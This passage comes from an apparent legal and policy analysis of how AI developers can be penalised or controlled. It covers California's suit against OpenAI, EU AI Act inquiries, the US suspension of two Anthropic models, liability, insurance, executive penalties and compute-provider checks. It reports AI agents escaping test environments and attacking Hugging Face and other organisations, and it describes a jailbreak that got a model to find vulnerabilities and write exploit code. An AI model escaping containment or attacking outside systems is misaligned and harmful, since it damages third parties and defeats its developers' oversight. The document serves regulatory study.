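OpenAI has not accepted the state's account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the company's efforts since July to understand and address what its models had done. Other developers have reported similar incidents. That may be an argument for more lawsuits, but it could help OpenAI if the court considers what precautions were normal in the industry. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

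### Counting the violations

California's figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI's own answers to the attorney general's office. Rijo notes that the company had made only 27 such incidents public. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has confirmed that they were 80 separate cyberattacks. The state might struggle to prove an unfair business practice if an agent broke a rule inside OpenAI's own network and affected no outsider.

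The $200,000 total for 80 violations doubles if the court holds both OpenAI companies liable for all of them. Other ways of counting violations, at the same $2,500 each, give very different totals.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty on one company | Penalty on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident that OpenAI made public | 27 | $67,500 | $135,000 |
| A loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
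| An agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| A person whom OpenAI misled | 800,000 | $2 billion | $4 billion |

The last row shows that it would take 800,000 violations at $2,500 each to reach $2 billion. California has not alleged that many, but 800,000 is fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 900 million people the state says use ChatGPT each week. The state would have to persuade the court to count people instead of incidents, and show that OpenAI's statements about safety reached those people and were misleading. The judge could also set a much lower rate than $2,500.

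This uncertainty weakens deterrence. A developer could reasonably estimate that careless testing might cost it anything from the price of a car to several billion dollars. A cautious company will prepare for the high figure, but one under pressure to release a model is more likely to assume the low one.

The other remedies could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. California wants the company to give up profits from the practices the state is complaining about, according to the Associated Press. In the invented case, losing the $500 million gain would cost the developer a quarter as much as a $2 billion fine. OpenAI's gain would be much harder to calculate, because the court would need to estimate how much money or time the company saved by securing and monitoring its tests badly. California also wants orders requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments,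 as Engadget reported in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

The suit also exposes a problem with penalties per incident. Regulators learn about most failures inside a laboratory from the developer, and California complains that OpenAI has told it little beyond the total. If each incident a company admits counts as another violation, the company has a reason to look less closely and report less. SB 53's penalty for failing to report would not change this much, because it applies only if somebody discovers the omission, and a company could think a $1 million fine worth risking to keep a damaging incident secret. A regulator could correct the incentive by reducing the penalty for incidents a developer reports promptly and raising it for those it conceals.

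### The EU's inquiries

The European Commission has also begun to examine the incidents at OpenAI, along with those at Anthropic, whose Claude models attacked three organisations during tests. It asked both companies for information in October 2026, according to Bloomberg. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reported that the Commission's AI Office sent the requests on the advice of a group of scientific experts, which met on 9 October. The questions covered security, outside evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

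A request for information comes before formal proceedings, though some reports described these requests as an investigation. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. Article 2 and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model both exclude research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Article 2 still covers "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not seem to fit an escape from a laboratory. Some legal experts therefore conclude that the Commission has no power over models still in testing, according to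 Punto Informatico.

A Commission official read the Act differently, telling Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official believes this happened with Hugging Face. This reading seems to conflict with the Commission's own guidelines, under which a developer's duty to assess and reduce risk starts with pre-training. The two positions are compatible only if the guidelines cover only models that the developer later releases, which would leave a model kept for internal use outside the Act until something goes wrong.

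The official's reading would also make the fine a weak deterrent. Two developers could test their models equally carelessly, and only the one whose agents escaped and caused trouble in Europe would have broken the rules. Suppose careless testing leads to such an escape one time in ten, and the Commission fines a quarter of the developers responsible. A careless developer then has a 2.5% chance of being fined, so the fine would have to be $20 billion to offset a $500 million gain from carelessness. Under Article 101, the Commission could impose that only on a company with turnover of at least about $667 billion.

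Bloomberg's sources described another theory, in which a developer breaches the Act by failing to assess risk during internal research. The developer could then be in breach even if no model escaped, and the attack on Hugging Face would be evidence of the breach but not a requirement for it. This theory would deter developers more, but it is harder to reconcile with the research exemption.

The Commission may be able to proceed against OpenAI without winning this argument. CBS News reported that only one of the two models in the July test was unreleased. If the other, GPT-5.6, was already on sale in the EU at the time, OpenAI had to manage its risks, and the exemption for research before release would not apply. But the agents ran on both models, so the Commission would have to establish how much GPT-5.6 contributed.

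OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began. The duties had applied for a year by then, but the attack happened some weeks before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found failures that continued into August, or if a company gave misleading answers to the October requests.

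Politics will also affect the chance of a fine. Bloomberg noted that the probes could increase tension with the United States, whose president, Donald Trump, has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A large fine might therefore expose the EU to trade retaliation, a risk that a regulator in California does not have to consider.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

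Much of the European dispute arises because the Act attaches duties to a model, so regulators must establish which model an incident involved, whether it crossed a threshold and whether it had reached the market. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which would instead place the main duties on companies that spend above a certain amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change faster than legislators can define them.

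Changes in how companies build models give further reason to doubt that training size is a good measure of danger. When governments first proposed thresholds based on training compute, about 99% of it went into pre-training. By 2025 observers estimated that later stages took 10 to 20%, and they expected that share to grow. A finished model can also perform better when it has more computing power to work through a question. Developers increasingly combine several models with other software, so the danger may lie in the combination. The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, worked together and ran on two models.

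Automated research makes thresholds even harder to apply. Suppose a developer uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then trains an equally capable new model with too little computing power to reach the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should be regulated because the old one was, and how the answer should change if human researchers did part of the work. Lawmakers could choose an answer, but American states might choose differently, and developers could adjust their training runs to stay below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit those runs closely, which would be expensive and wouldn't make anybody safer.

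A duty on the company can also cover conduct that has little to do with any one model, such as protecting research secrets or watching for employees who sabotage safety systems. Most of what California alleges against OpenAI, including an insecure test environment and poor monitoring, concerns how the company works rather than a particular model. A rule requiring every large developer to secure and monitor its tests would have applied to OpenAI in July without any argument about when a model reaches the market.

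A spending threshold would cover the start-up with $3 billion and no sales, which SB 53's revenue test leaves out. But it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying techniques that larger rivals had paid to develop. A group could also divide its research among several companies to keep each below the threshold. SB 53 addresses this problem in its revenue test by adding together the revenue of all affiliates, and a spending test could do the same with their spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want to abolish rules for models and uses altogether, so a narrower rule could remain for dangerous models from small developers.

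Entity-based duties also affect how a fine should work. Missing documents and unreported incidents are fairly easy to count, so a penalty per violation suits them. A year of inadequate monitoring is harder to count, because it might be one violation, or 365, or 80 if each loss of control counts separately. A maximum fine based on the company's turnover or research spending avoids most of that argument, because the regulator can set the amount according to how serious the failure was and how much the company gained from it.

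## Stop orders, liability and personal penalties

If a developer has only $1.2 billion to lose, raising a fine above that amount gives it no further reason to comply. A government can still order it to withdraw a model, and a court can imprison one of its executives, because neither measure depends on the company's ability to pay. Lawsuits by victims depend on the company having enough money, so some proposals for AI liability would require developers to pay before a catastrophe happens or to insure against one.

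### Orders under the AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before asking for risk reduction, the Commission must evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern. The Act sets no such test for withdrawal, even though that is the harsher measure. A withdrawal request, like the others, need only be necessary and appropriate.

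The Act calls these measures requests, and the Commission can punish a developer that refuses one only with another fine, subject to the same upper limit. Article 101 does not include the daily penalties that the Commission can impose in competition cases. A developer that is not deterred by fines could therefore ignore a request too, although its European customers might be less willing to keep using a model that the Commission wanted withdrawn.

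Even when the developer obeys it, a stop order is better at ending a breach than at discouraging one. Suppose each month on the market is worth $100 million to the developer in the invented case, so skipping the risk assessment gains it five months and $500 million. If the Commission then has the model withdrawn for the five months it takes to finish the assessment, the developer loses everything it gained. But if the Commission catches only one breach in four, the expected loss is $125 million, and skipping the assessment is still profitable. An order would have to last 20 months to cost the developer as much as a $2 billion fine. The assessment would be finished for the last 15 of those months, so the Commission would have no safety reason to keep the model off the market.

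### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93. In June 2026 it stopped two models anyway, using export law.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

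At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Since it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

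Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The researchers got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. It says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the code.

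That evidence comes from the company itself, and there were other signs that the safeguards were weak. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute announced his own jailbreak on launch day. His team had needed a few hours to get malicious answers out of Fable, and two more days to make it sometimes carry out several malicious steps in a row.

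The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, claims that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding over a narrow flaw. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and calls the facts murky. If Sacks is right, the order was a last resort, which would make the 90-minute deadline easier to defend.

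The Commerce Department ended the suspension in stages. On 26 June it let a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and a share of its computing power for official research. The order therefore changed the developer's conduct, and much faster than a fine could have.

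### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has used such notices fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, this order was unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

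After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions the department had cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The department did not explain in the letter how such uses related to Fable, or why the order also covered everyone from Canada or France. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

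Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, without ever receiving the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

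The government's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay is sceptical, because export law does not treat ordinary compiled software as "released" to a foreigner in the United States merely because a determined engineer could reconstruct the source code. Rozenshtein finds the government's general authority more plausible, especially over the weights. But a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any of its users. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

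### Who bore the cost

Customers lost access first, and many of them were American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that companies with no foreign staff could also lose service, and that businesses might have to trace every internal tool that sent requests to the two models.

One customer, Legion, sued the government on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). The American start-up, which makes software for lawyers and has Canadian staff, claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the export statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, which helped Legion but left open whether the order was lawful.

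The timing was bad for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* described staff rushing to Washington to resolve the dispute. Anthropic later listed the episode in its prospectus among the government actions that could harm its business, and warned that similar actions could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

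The direct loss of sales was probably modest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* cites the prospectus for Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. Losing all of it for 18 days would have cost about $1.6 billion, but Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and the two it withdrew were only three days old.

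Some competitors gained. Within a day of the order, the Chinese developer Zhipu announced a new model that anyone could download and no government could recall, and its shares closed 33% higher the following Monday, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Investor and Informant*.

### Amazon's part in the order

Amazon had unusually mixed interests. It has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, although AI Central gives a figure of more than $8 billion. It is also a major cloud supplier to Anthropic, which has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with it between May 2026 and April 2036. Amazon also uses its cloud service to sell models that compete with Claude, none of which the order affected.

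Wheatley, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials to tell them what his researchers had found. The Irish Times's sources understood that Jassy raised broader concerns about frontier models and did not focus on Anthropic. AI Central reported that at least five other companies contacted the administration during those two days.

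Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, refused to confirm or deny the call when members of Congress asked him about it in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026), but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

There is little evidence that Amazon had an ulterior motive. It showed its findings to Anthropic before anyone else, and as an investor and supplier it loses money when Anthropic can't sell its best model. Its conflict of interest is still a good reason to check such a tip independently. Kessler said this kind of assessment is the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to The Irish Times' sources, agencies in that department had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days earlier.

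Amazon apparently found the flaw by prompting the model, as any other customer could have done. Its role as Anthropic's compute provider gave it influence and a reason to be listened to, but did not make it better able to detect the flaw.

### Speed, proportion and procedure

The department stopped both models within hours of sending its letter, whereas California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over an attack in July. If a model really is helping criminals break into power stations, a lawsuit filed months later comes too late to stop it, so some kind of emergency power seems necessary.

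Whether the order was proportionate depends on what the government was trying to prevent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards. Under the first, a government asks whether a model gives an attacker something that isn't already available elsewhere. Under the second, it acts on any dangerous capability, whatever other models can do, because it can't take a capability back once it has spread. Anthropic's tests, if they are right, make the order very hard to justify under the first standard. The second could justify it, but would then seem to require the same treatment for OpenAI's comparable models, which the order didn't cover.

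Using export law made the order much less precise, because it restricted access by nationality when the worry was about hacking. An American criminal could have kept using Fable while allied governments were cut off. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told The Irish Times that the order came just when allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence. An order to block requests about software vulnerabilities until Anthropic fixed the flaw would have addressed the danger more directly, and most customers would barely have noticed.

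The procedure is the weakest part. The Commerce Department did not identify any rule that Anthropic had broken by releasing a model with an imperfect safeguard, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently build a perfect one. In that sense the suspension was not a penalty, although it cost the company as much as one. Kessler confirmed that the department had not consulted other agencies and said that it did not have to. He added that companies now know his bureau has tools to use against those who ignore the government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release, which suggests that participation is not entirely voluntary.

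Without published reasons, people outside government cannot easily rule out a grudge. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked the two disputes. The administration said they were unrelated.

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such orders. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it does so under a transparent statute. To keep the process fast, the law could let an official suspend a model at once, but have the order lapse after a few days unless a judge renews it. The developer would get to see and answer the evidence while the model was still off the market.

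A government can also go to court first. In late September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*. That request goes further than Article 93 or the Fable order because it covers development as well as release. Granting it would also require a judge to supervise research that few judges would understand well.

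### Strict liability

Stop orders require a government willing to act, but liability lets people harmed by a developer sue it themselves. In most American accident lawsuits they must prove negligence, whereas under strict liability they need to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm.

Courts already apply strict liability to a few activities that stay dangerous however careful people are. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when the crew does everything right. He argues that advanced AI belongs in the same class because its makers say that the models are getting better at hacking and that guardrails will always be imperfect. Anthropic came close to admitting that reasonable care doesn't remove the risk when it defended Fable by saying that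 no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

Strict liability would also spare juries from having to decide what counts as reasonable care. In a negligence claim over the Hugging Face attack, a jury would have to work out how a careful laboratory isolates its agents, which is difficult because practice changes every few months. Under strict liability, the developer would have to judge which precautions were worth taking and whether the test was worth running at all.

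DT Next's editorial *Product liability* cites a precedent from early aviation. American lawmakers made the operators of early aircraft strictly liable for damage on the ground. Most states have since gone back to negligence, so strict liability need not be permanent.

The idea gained support in the autumn of 2026, after months of reports about agents breaking into other organisations' systems. According to The Indian Express, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sacks, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, all endorsed holding AI companies liable. These unlikely allies may not agree on much beyond the principle, which is compatible with either standard. Nvidia, as a chip supplier, would also benefit if liability stopped with the developer.

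Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises the objection that strict liability could curtail open models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers that release such models can't monitor users, cut them off or charge them enough to cover the expected claims, as they could if they kept the models on their own servers. They might still have to pay if a stranger strips out the safeguards and attacks a hospital, so they would probably stop publishing their strongest models. Some people would welcome that, but researchers and small companies would lose out. Lawmakers could limit liability to harms that the developer could have foreseen on release, but that would bring back much of the argument about reasonable care.

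Kahn also warns that developers might move into their customers' markets. Suppose a developer earns $1 million a year by supplying a model to a medical software company, and is strictly liable for $5 million in expected injuries to patients. It can raise its price, or it can drop the customer and sell the medical product itself. Selling the product itself would give it all of the revenue and control over how doctors use the model. Strict liability could therefore give the largest developers an even greater share of the economy. Contracts in which customers agree to cover claims would reduce the problem, but only where customers have enough money to pay them.

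### Damages for near misses

Liability has a more basic weakness when the possible harm is enormous. A company can't fully pay for a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets, and after a large enough disaster there may be no functioning court to make it pay. But ordinary accidents may cost it little. Porcaro concedes, for example, that the data lost in the OpenAI breaches was fairly harmless.

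In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been far worse. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk it took, even though no catastrophe occurred. Weil would allow this without proof of malice or recklessness, which American courts normally require for punitive damages.

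Suppose a careless release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to the public is $1 billion. The same carelessness has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small incident with $10 million in damage.

| | Chance | What the developer pays | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, with $20 billion in assets | 0.1% | $20 billion | $20 million |
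| Small incident, ordinary damages | 10% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Small incident, with punitive damages added | 10% | about $10 billion | about $1 billion |

Ordinary liability makes the developer bear about $21 million of a $1 billion risk. To cover the rest, the court divides the uncovered risk by the chance of a small incident and adds the result, nearly $10 billion, to the damages.

Weil would set higher punitive damages where the precautions that prevent a small incident also make a catastrophe less likely. If an agent escapes from a test and damages a company's records, better containment would have reduced both risks, so punitive damages would give developers a reason to take the right precaution. If a chatbot libels a politician, however, the developer could prevent a repetition without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

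The award also depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If one expert puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the first estimate produces an award of about $10 billion and the second about $100 million. Courts do assess uncertain risks, but they usually have some record of past accidents to work from.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy due process. The award in the example is about 1,000 times as large. A statute authorising such awards would have the advantage of giving developers fair warning, but it couldn't remove the constitutional limit. The proposal also works only if the developer has $10 billion. A developer with $1.2 billion would face an expected cost of at most $120 million from the small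 incident.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would deal with poorer developers by requiring them to buy liability insurance. This also brings the cost forward, because a developer has to pay the premium before the training run or release. Whether it changes the developer's decision depends on how much more the insurer charges careless developers.

In the hypothetical case, the insurer could cancel the developer's gain only by adding $500 million to the premium for an unassessed run. On a $10 billion policy, that increase is a fair price only if an assessment lowers the chance of a full payout by five percentage points. An insurer with no claims history might guess that it lowers the chance by one point. A simpler rule would forbid insurers to cover unassessed runs, which would make them gatekeepers.

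The nuclear industry shows how a government can organise insurance for very large accidents. Under America's Price-Anderson Act, the operator of each large reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a common pool, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion. Because operators help pay for each other's accidents, each has a reason to care how its rivals behave. But the Act also caps the industry's liability at about that total, so the public bears the risk of any larger loss, and AI developers would very likely ask for a similar cap.

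Weil's two remedies can also conflict. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, does not let companies insure themselves against punitive damages. A developer there could insure against the $10 million incident but not the $10 billion award, unless the legislature made an exception.

Some proposals would reduce liability in exchange for outside checks. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified its model. This would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but it would also have shifted losses onto victims whenever the certifier missed something, and encouraged developers to look for a lenient certifier. A developer could rely on such a defence in court only if it appeared in the enacted text.

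### Penalties on executives

When a company gains $500 million from a breach, each person in it gains much less. Suppose the executive who decides to skip the assessment earns a $4 million bonus for the early launch. If the chance of a penalty is 25%, a personal penalty of $16 million, less than 1% of the fine needed to deter the company, is enough to offset the bonus. Prison and industry bans also deter executives who have put their money out of reach.

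The mildest form of personal liability makes an executive sign for the company's compliance. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies to certify their financial reports. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. SB 1047, the vetoed California AI bill, would have required a chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a statement of compliance. Signing makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance later. But it also gives executives a reason to word their statements carefully, and the absence of catastrophic risk is harder to certify than a set of accounts.

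Britain has gone further in banking. Under its Senior Managers Regime, in force since 2016, each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts, for which the bank had already paid £48.65 million in fines. A similar rule for AI might name one person as responsible for isolating test environments, which would have made OpenAI's failure in July much easier to trace to a decision.

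The harshest version of personal liability is the American "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, which lets courts convict executives who had the power to prevent a violation and didn't, even if they knew nothing about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. Two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, were each sentenced to three months in prison after their company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

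This doctrine applies only where a statute creates a suitable offence, as American food and drug law does. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates one for AI. Khan maintains that law enforcers can already charge chief executives who release dangerous or unvetted products, according to The Indian Express. Such charges may be difficult to bring over incidents like the one in July. The federal hacking statute, for example, applies to intentional access, and OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that its agents were responsible.

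The best evidence that personal liability changes conduct comes from New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could lose their own wealth if their bank failed. New marital property laws protected wives' wealth, but only for couples who married after the change. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) finds that banks whose managers had married later, and so had less to lose, borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The comparison is a good one because a banker's wedding date has little else to do with his attitude to risk.

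Modern evidence is weaker. In a 2020 evaluation by Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the rules for senior managers had improved behaviour, but firms have an incentive to tell their regulator that. Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on corporate crime and found clearer effects from combining inspection, education and punishment than from punishment alone. None of this work concerns AI companies, whose leaders may accept personal risks that bankers wouldn't, either for the money or because they believe in what they are building.

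If a company repays its executive's fine, the penalty falls on shareholders again and the executive pays nothing. British financial regulators forbid firms to pay such fines or to insure against them. American companies have more freedom to reimburse their officers, so a fine on an American executive may have little effect without a similar ban. A harder problem to fix is that executives who are liable only for what they know will prefer not to receive bad news from the safety team. The *Park* rule removes ignorance as an excuse, but it may also discourage careful people from taking the job.

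### Deleting a model

A court or regulator can also make a company destroy a model built unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission has done this in several privacy cases. In 2021 it had the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from its users' pictures. A settlement the next year made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms developed with data collected illegally from children. These orders are meant to stop a company from keeping the benefit of an offence after it has paid the fine.

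If the hypothetical developer had to delete its model, retraining it would cost $300 million in computing power. If this took five months, the developer would also lose $500 million in sales. The total loss of $800 million isn't enough to deter it when the chance of a penalty is 25%. But deleting a file doesn't require cash, so a court could order deletion as well as the largest fine that a poor developer can pay. A $1.2 billion fine would bring the total to the necessary $2 billion, provided that the developer could still pay it after losing the model.

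Deleting a model is a much better penalty for training on illegal data, where the whole model depends on the offence, than for skipping an assessment. A model whose developer skipped an assessment may be safe, and destroying it would waste $300 million to punish a failure that the developer could repair in five months. Courts and litigants have been cautious about deleting models even when the data was illegal. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy its pirated copies of their books, but not the models.

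It is also hard to verify that a developer has deleted a model. The weights are files that an employee can copy in an afternoon. A company could train a second model on the first one's answers before deleting it, and deletion is pointless once the weights have been published. A court could ask the developer for a sworn statement that no copies remain, but to check it, the court would need access to the servers where the developer stored and ran the model, many of which belong to compute providers.

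## What compute providers can see and be required to do

A compute provider records each customer's use of its servers for billing, but it normally cannot see the customer's code or data. It could meet some legal duties with these usage records alone, but others would require it to look beyond them.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require providers to verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for. They borrowed these know-your-customer rules from banking, where such checks help to catch money launderers, and built on a similar suggestion by Microsoft. Part of their aim was to close a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips but not from renting them. The checks would also show the government which US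 companies were training the largest models.

A year later, Heim and colleagues described four roles a provider could take on: securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers claim, and enforcing rules by withholding computing power. Security concerns the provider's own conduct. If thieves copy a model because the provider's security was lax, a government can penalise the provider for that failure without having to justify making it a gatekeeper for its customers. Good ordinary security stops opportunists, but Heim and colleagues think it almost certainly wouldn't stop state-backed hackers. The other three roles concern what the customer does, and they arise roughly in the order of the steps in a rental.

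### Identifying the customer

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, before a large rental begins, the provider would collect the customer company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who really control the company or own at least 25% of it. The provider would check these details against government registries and sanctions lists, and report customers who fit an official "high-risk" profile. Warning signs might include money from an unclear source or a request for far more computing power than current leading models need.

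Ownership matters because a company that can't rent under its own name may set up another company to do so. In the invented case, checking the developer's name would achieve nothing by itself, since everyone knows who it is. The check would help if the developer rented through a shell company in a third country, or if a regulator later needed to know which company to fine.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on this work in 2022. Compute providers would have a much easier job if the duty applied only to customers buying enough computing power to train a frontier model. In 2023 Egan and Heim suggested that it start at about the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. That would have covered only a handful of models. With so few customers to check, a provider could investigate each one closely, though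 it could still be fooled by forged documents or by a respectable customer that secretly resells its access.

### Estimating the size of the job

Providers bill by the hour for each chip, and an hour on a chip converts fairly easily into arithmetic operations:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (operations per second on each chip × 3,600)

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done by multiplying the chip-hours it has billed by the speed of the chips. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. At the $300 million contract price in the invented case, each chip-hour costs about $4.30.

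The answer depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of the same size would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days, or 130 million chip-hours, which implies only about 2.1 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip. At that speed, a customer that had bought 100 million chip-hours would be under a 10^26 FLOP threshold, but on the earlier assumption it would be over. A law that sets a threshold in FLOP therefore needs to specify what speed providers should assume or require them to measure the work done. Chips contain counters that record how much work they do, and power use gives a rougher indication.

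A customer's total usage is also only an upper limit on the size of any one training run. A customer could use 69 million chip-hours to train thirty small models, or to answer questions from the public with a finished one. The provider can therefore use the total to reliably rule out a large training run by a small customer, but only to suspect one by a large customer.

Many big customers specify in the contract how much compute they will use in total, which gives the provider time to check them before the work starts. Others add chips as they go. Egan and Heim would therefore require providers to track each customer's running total and complete the checks before it reaches the threshold.

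### Keeping records and reporting

Keeping records is the easiest duty for providers to meet, because they already store customers' details and usage for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. A law would mostly need to specify what they must keep and for how long. After something goes wrong, the records can help investigators find out who trained a model and where. This raises the probability of a penalty in Becker's formula without requiring the provider to judge anyone's conduct.

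A reporting duty goes further because the provider must tell the government about certain runs without being asked, so the government could learn of a run in time to interrupt it. The provider could report every run above the threshold or, as Heim and colleagues suggest for most kinds of data, only those that gave it reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Reporting them all would reveal more about innocent customers, but it wouldn't depend on the provider's willingness to suspect a client worth $300 million.

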